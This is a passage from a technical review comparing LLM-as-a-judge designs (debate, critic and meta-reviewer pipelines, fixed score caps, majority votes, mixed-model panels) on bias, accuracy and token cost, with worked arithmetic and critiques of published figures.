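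Chen and colleagues also tried to measure conformity. They take the papers on which the human or model decision agrees with the majority of reviewers, and calculate the share of these on which the conference's actual decision agrees too. This coefficient is 1.00 for humans, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.125 for GPT-3.5, and they interpret a lower value as more conformity. However, humans must score 1.00 because their decision is the conference's decision, and a model could get a low score without using the reviews at all. The coefficient therefore provides almost no evidence about conformity.

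### Biases in a debate and under a meta-judge

A more useful comparison comes from *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which models judged 919 pairs of answers in two ways. The pairs came from MT-Bench and another set of human preferences.

In the debate, a judge scores both answers, and a critic then reads the scores, criticises them and gives its own. The critic's prompt encourages it to disagree. The judge can revise its scores in each of three rounds, and its last scores decide the winner. In the other design, two to four different models judge the pair independently. A meta-judge reads their judgements and either selects one or writes its own.

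Ma and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect a sound judge, and measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same. This table gives the average change in that share compared with a single judge, in percentage points, calculated from the midpoints of their published intervals.

| Change to the prompt | One round of debate | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | −9.4 | +0.1 |
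| Make one answer longer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Ask the judge to reason about the task first | −11.1 | −2.0 |
| All four together | −8.3 | −1.4 |

Debate made the verdicts much less stable, and two more rounds didn't restore their stability. The share of one judge's MT-Bench verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places fell from 77.2% to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3 as critic, but only to 75.4% with Llama 3.3 70B. With a meta-judge, the loss was about 1.9 points when it read two judgements, and not significant when it read three or four.

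The third row comes closest to testing conformity. Adding one sentence about what most people prefer changed 22–31% of the single judges' verdicts, depending on the model and the set of answers, and both designs raised that share slightly. A critic's claim that "most reviewers would agree" might have a similar effect on a meta-reviewer.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but they may also have measured noise. A debate has more calls than a single judgement, and each call can vary. A critic that looks for reasons to disagree could tip a close verdict in different directions on different runs, even with the same prompt. Ma and colleagues don't report how often a debate reverses its verdict when rerun unchanged, a control that *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* used. Some of the changed verdicts in the fourth row may also be improvements, since reasoning before giving a verdict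 can help a judge.

This is also the closest thing to a comparison of parallel and sequential critics, and the parallel design did better. But the parallel judges had neutral prompts and came from several models, while the debate's critic was told to disagree. A cleaner experiment would keep one advocate, one critic and one meta-reviewer, and change only whether the advocate and critic can read each other's texts.

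Ma and colleagues also added a judge that can't have position bias, because a method called PINE changes how it processes the two answers. When this judge acted as the critic in a debate, GPT-4o-mini became more stable when the answers swapped places on MT-Bench (83.1% after three rounds, against 79.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone). It had little effect as one of the judges under a meta-judge, because the meta-judge selected its judgement less often than chance. The meta-judge evidently didn't identify which judgement was free of this bias. PINE was running on an older Qwen model, so its explanations may have been less convincing than the others.

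### Four roles and fixed score caps

One proposed remedy is to stop the meta-reviewer from deciding how much certain flaws matter. Wahi (2026) proposes this in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, after months of using LLM judges to assess contracts and code. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness although it kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never released it. A human expert gave it 1. Another judge gave a 4 to a library that caught and silently discarded every error, and praised this as defensive programming. That judge had described the error handling but treated a serious fault as a strength, so a critic pointing it out might not have changed the score.

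Wahi therefore proposes four roles:

1. The examiner lists facts about the code, such as which resources it acquires and releases, what happens to errors, and which tests exist. It may not give scores or comment on quality.
2. The advocate argues for the highest score that this record supports.
3. The challenger argues against the code. Some of its findings trigger a fixed cap on the score if they prove true.
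4. The adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the record, drops speculative ones, and writes its reasons before its scores.

A verified critical resource leak or unhandled failure caps robustness at 2 out of 5. Raw global state or putting everything in one huge file caps maintainability at 2. If any quality scores 3 or below, the overall score can't be higher than that.

Here is an invented function with a leak like the one in the first case:

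```python
def handle(requests):
    for r in requests:
        buf = lib.alloc(len(r.body))   # memory from a C library
        lib.copy(buf, r.body)
        yield lib.parse(buf)
```

The function is short and readable, but it never frees `buf`. With 100 requests a second of 1 MB each, it would use up 8 GB of memory in 80 seconds.

The examiner records that the third line allocates memory, that no line releases it, and that there are no tests. The advocate points to the clear names and the simple structure, and argues for 4 on robustness, 4 on maintainability and 4 overall. The challenger reports the leak and adds that `lib.parse` might hang on malformed input. Nothing in the record supports the second complaint, so the adjudicator drops it. It confirms the leak, and the caps give

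robustness = min(4, 2) = 2
overall = min(4, 2) = 2.

Maintainability stays at 4. The overall score can't be above 2, however good the advocate's case was. It could be lower; the expert in the real case gave a 1 for robustness.

The caps are only as reliable as the examiner's record. Suppose `lib.parse` frees the memory itself, as functions in some C libraries do. There is no leak, but the record still shows an allocation without a release, so the cap would lower a sound function's score to 2. If the examiner instead overlooks an allocation that does leak, the challenger has nothing in the record to cite, and the leak doesn't lower the score. Later calls inherit the error, as before, but one call can now mislead three others. Letting the adjudicator read the code would help, and so would a conventional leak detector, which is less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

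The design is untested. Wahi has not run the four roles together on any benchmark and makes no claims about their performance.

### What helped a single judge

Wahi tested six versions of a single judge's prompt on 54 directories of code. The table shows how many of the judge's overall scores exactly matched the reference scores, and the average difference between the two.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
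|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi rewrote the rubric in four rounds, which did not improve the results. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric the same and only had the judge write its reasons before its score, and both measures improved. D3's single-call baseline and all of Song and colleagues' judges give their scores first, so they might have improved with the same change.

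The evidence for this is thin, though. The gain over the fifth round is five directories, and even if no directory got worse, a change that one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16. The drop in average error is more encouraging, but human engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model. The same prompt had reached 80% on the 15 directories used to tune it. If those are the 15 that the engineers scored, it matched the model's scores on only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

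Rounds 3 and 5 already included score caps in the prompt, and agreement did not rise. Wahi attributes this to a judge being able to ignore a rubric's instructions but not the order in which it has to write. If so, caps in the challenger's prompt could fail the same way in the four-role design. It would be safer to have the adjudicator report only whether each finding is true and let an ordinary program lower the scores. A single judge could use the same program by answering a checklist of the same defects before it gives a score. This would be the right baseline for testing whether the advocate and the challenger add anything.

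## What the extra calls cost, and what else they could buy

A developer with the budget for an advocate, a critic and a meta-reviewer could instead buy several single-call verdicts, longer reasoning or a stronger model. Few studies so far compare a pipeline with these alternatives at the same price, and some of the published costs are inconsistent.

### The price of three calls

Providers charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Let x be the length of the item, r the length of the rubric, c the length of each critique and v the length of the verdict. Let p be the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. Measured in input tokens, a single call costs

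x + r + pv.

In the pipeline, all three calls read the item and the rubric, and the developer pays for each critique twice, once as output and once as input to the meta-reviewer. Leaving out the stance prompts, which are short, the total is

3(x + r) + 2pc + 2c + pv.

Suppose that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, each critique has 600 tokens and the verdict has 300. For an 8,000-token paper with a 500-token rubric, the single call costs as much as 8,500 + 1,500 = 10,000 input tokens. The pipeline costs 25,500 for reading the paper and rubric three times, 6,000 for writing the two critiques, 1,200 for reading them and 1,500 for writing the verdict. The total is 34,200, or 3.4 times as much as the single call. For a 300-token answer with a 200-token rubric, the single call costs 2,000 and the pipeline costs 10,200, or 5.1 times as much. At $2 per million input tokens,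 the pipeline would cost about 7 cents for the paper and 2 cents for the answer.

The ratio is higher for the short answer because the critiques are longer than the item. Writing and reading the critiques accounts for 7,200 of the 10,200. Limiting each critique to 200 tokens would cut the ratio from 5.1 to 2.7 for the answer, but only from 3.4 to 2.9 for the paper. A designer could save more on the paper by not sending it to the meta-reviewer, as in the AI Scientist. That would lower the ratio to 2.6, but the meta-reviewer couldn't check objections against it.

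Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and providers usually bill that reasoning as output. If every call uses 2,000 reasoning tokens, the ratio for the short answer falls from 5.1 to about 3.4, although each verdict costs far more than it would without reasoning.

### Waiting time and prompt caching

The advocate and the critic can run at the same time if neither reads the other's text. At 100 tokens a second, and ignoring the time to process the input, a single call takes 3 seconds and the pipeline takes 9 seconds with the two running together. If the critic has to wait for the advocate, the pipeline takes 15 seconds. Five independent votes can run at the same time, so they take no longer than one. The delay matters if a chatbot has to check an answer before showing it to a user, but it hardly matters if a program grades essays overnight.

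With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when another call begins with exactly the same text. To benefit, a developer has to put the rubric and the item before the stance prompt. The next table shows costs as multiples of the cost of one call, assuming that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price.

| Method | Short answer | Paper | Paper, with caching |
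|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call that first reasons for 300 tokens | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Vote of three calls | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.47 |
| Advocate, critic and meta-reviewer | 5.10 | 3.42 | 1.89 |
| Vote of five calls | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.94 |

Three votes from a single-call judge use as many calls as the pipeline, but on a short answer the pipeline costs as much as five votes. Comparing the two at an equal number of calls can therefore be unfair to voting, and studies would do better to match the cost.

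Providers often cache only prompts above a minimum length, so a 500-token prompt may not qualify. If the advocate and the critic start at the same moment, the provider may charge full price for both calls because the cache is still empty. Starting the second call slightly later avoids this.

### What CourtEval and D3 report

Kumar and colleagues estimate a 12-fold running time for CourtEval because it uses four rounds of three calls each. The grader's first score brings the total to at least 13 calls.

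The CourtEval paper reports that one score with GPT-4o costs $0.0377, for 19,287 input tokens and 2,712 output tokens. That figure assumes prices of $1.25 and $5 per million tokens. Elsewhere the paper lists GPT-4o's prices as $2.50 and $10, which would double the cost to about $0.075. The lower prices match OpenAI's discount for batches of jobs that can wait, but using it would mean waiting for a separate batch at every step of CourtEval. Each score covers only one criterion, so at the full price, scoring all four SummEval criteria would cost about $0.30 per summary, or about $480 for the 1,600 summaries.

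The cost ratio in dollars is probably higher than 12. A judge that reads 1,000 tokens and returns only a number would cost about $0.0025 at the same prices, so CourtEval would cost roughly 30 times as much.

The pipeline is still much cheaper than human evaluation, as Kumar and colleagues point out, but so is a single call, so the saving over human raters is no reason to choose the pipeline. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that human raters would cost about $82,000 for 19,500 comparisons, or $4.20 each, and that a cheap single-call judge could make all 19,500 for less than $7.

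Harrasse and colleagues report these costs for D3 and its baselines on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Tokens | Reported cost | Tokens relative to a single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 850 | $0.09 | 1.0 |
| ChatEval | 2,800 | $0.28 | 3.3 |
| MORE | 3,050 | $0.31 | 3.6 |
| SAMRE | 4,650 | $0.47 | 5.5 |

(The text of the paper gives SAMRE's cost as 4.65 times that of a single judge, perhaps a misreading of 4,650 tokens.)

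The token counts look too low. MORE needs 14 calls for its six advocates, two merging steps, one judge and five jurors. A total of 3,050 tokens would allow 218 per call, and the judge's instructions alone are about that long. SAMRE averaged 2.71 rounds, each with two advocate calls and one or two judge calls. Adding five juror calls brings its total to about 13 to 16.

A rough estimate shows how large the gap might be. If the single judge's instructions and output use about 450 of its 850 tokens, the question and the two answers use the other 400. The advocates' word limits give the approximate length of their arguments. The other figures, such as 100 tokens for a juror's instructions, are guesses.

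| Calls in MORE | Tokens read per call | Tokens written per call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six advocates | 500 | 110 | 3,660 |
| Two merging calls | 830 | 200 | 2,060 |
| One judge | 1,100 | 200 | 1,300 |
| Five jurors | 900 | 150 | 5,250 |
| All 14 calls | | | 12,270 |

On these assumptions, MORE uses about 14 times as many tokens as a single call, instead of 3.6. The five jurors alone would read 4,500 tokens if each read the whole transcript, so the total of 3,050 can't include all of that reading. Harrasse and colleagues may have counted each text once, even if several calls read it, or counted only the tokens the models wrote.

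The dollar figures, by contrast, are too high. They all work out at about $100 per million tokens, whereas OpenAI's list price for GPT-4 Turbo was $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 850 tokens of a single call could not have cost more than 3 cents. The rate in the cost table is about ten times the input price, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The same rate even applies to PandaLM, a specialised open-source judge. At list prices, the 12,270 tokens estimated for MORE would cost about $0.16, and a single call just over $0.01.

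The advice on choosing between the two protocols is also hard to follow. SAMRE is 1.2 points more accurate than MORE and uses 52% more tokens according to the table, or 42% more according to the text. Harrasse and colleagues write that SAMRE improves on MORE in 28% of cases. If that means SAMRE is right and MORE is wrong in 28% of cases, it is impossible, because MORE is wrong in only 14.9%.

### What five votes might achieve

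D3's published comparisons lack a plain vote of single-call judges. (D3's ablation does include juries, but it is unclear whether those jurors read the advocates' arguments.) If each of n votes is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

If five votes were independent and each had D3's single-judge accuracy of 72.5%, the majority would be correct 0.288 + 0.380 + 0.200 = 86.8% of the time. The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five votes are correct. This accuracy would be higher than both MORE (85.1%) and SAMRE (86.3%), with five calls and no advocates.

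For 13 independent votes, about as many calls as MORE makes, the formula gives 96%. Real votes would do worse because they are not independent. Feng and colleagues also cite a figure of 63% for how often human raters on MT-Bench agree with each other, and no judge could match such noisy labels 96% of the time.

To see how much correlation lowers the majority's accuracy, suppose that all five votes are copies of one vote with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. Any two votes then have a correlation of ρ, and the majority's accuracy in per cent is 72.5ρ + 86.8(1 − ρ).

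| Correlation between votes | Accuracy of five votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% |
| 0.12 | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 79.7% |
| 0.7 | 76.8% |
| 0.95 | 73.2% |

In this model, five votes match MORE only if their correlation is 0.12 or less. The single-model juries described earlier had correlations between 0.66 and 0.97, and D3's jurors seem to be in the same range, even with different personas. Two jurors who are each right with probability p, and whose votes have correlation ρ, disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of questions. D3's jurors disagreed on 10.5%, so at an accuracy of 75% their correlation would be 0.72.

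Voting over repeated calls with the baseline prompt would therefore probably not have reached D3's reported accuracy, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. The missing experiment would need only five calls per question, ideally with the debate judge's instructions, and its result could be compared with the 86.8%.

Extra calls can also be used to repeat the final judgment. When Khan and colleagues had a GPT-4 Turbo judge read the same debate several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, removing 19% of the errors. When the judge heard from a single adviser instead, more votes lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Voting makes the judge's most common verdict more likely to be the final one, so it helps on questions the judge usually gets right and hurts on questions where an adviser usually misleads it. Showing the judge two to four worked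 examples raised accuracy by about 6 points without any extra calls.

### Debate compared with a vote

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual way to compare debate with a simple vote. N agents each give an answer, and the baseline takes the most common one. In the debate, the agents then read each other's answers, revise their own over several rounds, and vote at the end. No agent has a fixed side. With five agents and three rounds, the debate uses 15 calls and the baseline uses five, so a small lead for the debate could come from the extra calls.

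The best recent evidence for debate comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had several models judge an item, read the earlier responses and judge again. The debate stops when all the judges agree or the rounds run out, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement. They report significant gains in accuracy over majority voting on several benchmarks, across different models and for both text and images. These gains suggest that debate can do more than voting alone. But the judges had no opposed roles, so the results are evidence for discussion and not for separate advocates and critics.

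To save calls, Hu and colleagues end the debate once the distribution of correct verdicts stops changing between rounds. As they describe it, this rule uses the number of judges who are correct on each item, so a developer would need items with known answers to apply it. The developer could then use the resulting number of rounds on new items.

They also offer a proof that debate beats the vote taken before it starts. In their model, each question has one correct interpretation, and every judge updates its belief in that interpretation by Bayes' rule after reading the other responses. The proof relies on a step that isn't true in general, which is that judges give better answers after reading a set of responses in which at least one favours the correct interpretation than after reading a set in which none does. Suppose one response makes the correct interpretation twice as likely relative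 to a wrong one, while four others each make it half as likely. Together they multiply its odds by 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, so a judge that starts with 50% belief in the correct interpretation ends at 11%. Five responses that all favour the wrong interpretation, but only by 1.1 to 1 each, would leave the same judge at 38%.

The proof also assumes that the responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. If four judges share a false belief, each reader counts it as four separate pieces of evidence. The proof also compares debate only with the opening vote, not with a vote that uses as many calls as the whole debate.

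Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach the opposite conclusion from a different model. Their agents also update by Bayes' rule, but they only count the answers they hear. Imagine an agent whose belief is an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. It hears one answer from a similar agent and adds a matching ball. That answer is right 70% of the time, so the expected share of right balls afterwards is

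0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.70,

the same as before. Individual agents change their minds, but their average accuracy is not expected to rise or fall from one round to the next. In mathematics, such a process is a martingale. Any expected gain over a single agent then comes from voting.

The two models differ mainly on whether a correct argument persuades more often than a wrong one. Hu and colleagues assume that the question fits the correct interpretation best, so judges who weigh the question have a reason to move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues don't assume this. Their model seems too pessimistic for a judge that can redo a calculation, but about right for one that can only see how many others disagree. Elasky and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since the judges that gained from a critique were the ones that kept checking solutions themselves.

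The results on creative writing in Persian are close to what the second model predicts. In *CLIN*, the average correlation with human ratings over six criteria was 0.33 for a vote of three models and 0.36 for a debate among the same three. Debate did better on five of the six criteria, but with only 200 texts, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Panels and mixed models

Feng and colleagues compared panels and debates with single judges by measuring whether a judge contradicts itself. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had the judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. One of their measures, for which lower is better, is the share of pairs on which the judge fails to reverse its verdict when the answers swap places. The answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from Gemini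 2.5 Flash.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Panel of those three | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Panel of those three | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| ChatEval with Qwen3 4B | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| ChatEval with Qwen3 30B | 26.1% | 51.8% |

Both panels did slightly better than their best member, which is a small gain for three calls, but a developer who doesn't know in advance which model is best would gain more. ChatEval made the verdicts much less consistent in three of the four comparisons. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the way the agents exchanged messages did not make ChatEval match the single judge.

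ChatEval did reduce Qwen3 30B's inconsistency on the hard set, from 64.9% to 51.8%. But the same model's baseline inconsistency on the hard set was 41.3% in the study's main test, and compared with that figure, ChatEval made it worse here too. The paper doesn't explain why the two baselines differ.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always preferred the longer answer would be almost perfectly consistent. Across 13 models, the less consistent ones made more errors on two benchmarks with known answers (correlations of 0.80 and 0.89), but this doesn't show that a method which lowers one model's consistency also lowers its accuracy.

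Mixing models may be more useful than adding roles. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue for mixing in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. According to Harrasse and colleagues, that team found that debate among copies of one model rarely beats simple baselines despite its higher cost, and that collaboration helps only when the models differ. D3 runs the same model in every role. The small gains from Feng and colleagues' panels support mixing only weakly, and the overlap between Claude's and GPT's errors on peer-review criticisms suggests a limit to how much it can help.

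A jury can also provide the strictness that designers want from a critic. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested juries of one to six open models that accept a database query only if every member considers it correct. The best single judge had a balanced accuracy of just under 70%, and some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries and their errors were independent, all three would accept a given wrong query only 22% of the time (0.6³). In the tests, the best pairs and trios improved only slightly on the best single judge, presumably because their members made many of the same mistakes. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Ullah and Serwadda didn't compare these juries with a majority vote or a critic.

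### Spending the budget on a better single call

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compares nine ways to reduce bias in LLM judges, none of which uses an advocate or a critic. The main results cover a plain prompt and four of these methods, with five models from 2024 and 2025. One method asks the judge to reason before its verdict, another adds a detailed rubric, and a third has it judge each pair in both orders, with a tie declared if the two verdicts disagree. The fourth combines the other three in two calls. The table gives human agreement averaged over the five models. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

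| Method | Calls | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Rubric | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reasoning first | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Both orders | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| All combined | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Two calls with the combined prompt gained 4.7 points on MT-Bench and lost 4.6 on LLMBar. The rule about ties explains much of this. People often call MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a tie verdict can be correct there, but in LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. Reasoning first was the only method that clearly raised the average on both sets, and it needs no second call.

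The averages hide large differences. The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench, a significant gain, but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. (These percentages are not comparable with D3's, because here a judge also has to predict which pairs people called a tie.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method reached 71.0% agreement, the highest in the study, at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method scored 1.5 points lower and cost about $0.015, or 15 times as much. With 400 pairs, the difference in agreement could easily be chance. Adding an advocate and a critic multiplies the cost by only three to five, so a developer on a fixed budget should probably compare models before comparing architectures.

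Some improvements to a single judge require few extra calls. Feng and colleagues had the judge write its own rubric for each question and then use it for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced inconsistency between the two orders of each pair by 16.1%, more than any of the panels did. Each question had 15 pairs, judged in both orders, so one extra call served 30 verdicts and increased the number of calls by about 3%. The method suits tournaments between many answers, but the proportional increase is larger when each question has only one pair.

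A developer could also keep the criticism without assigning opposed roles. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes two such methods for recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. One adds a warning about a specific bias to the judge's prompt. In the other, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of bias and then decides again. Comparing the second method with a critic at the same token budget would test whether the critic's fixed stance adds anything to the judge's own review.
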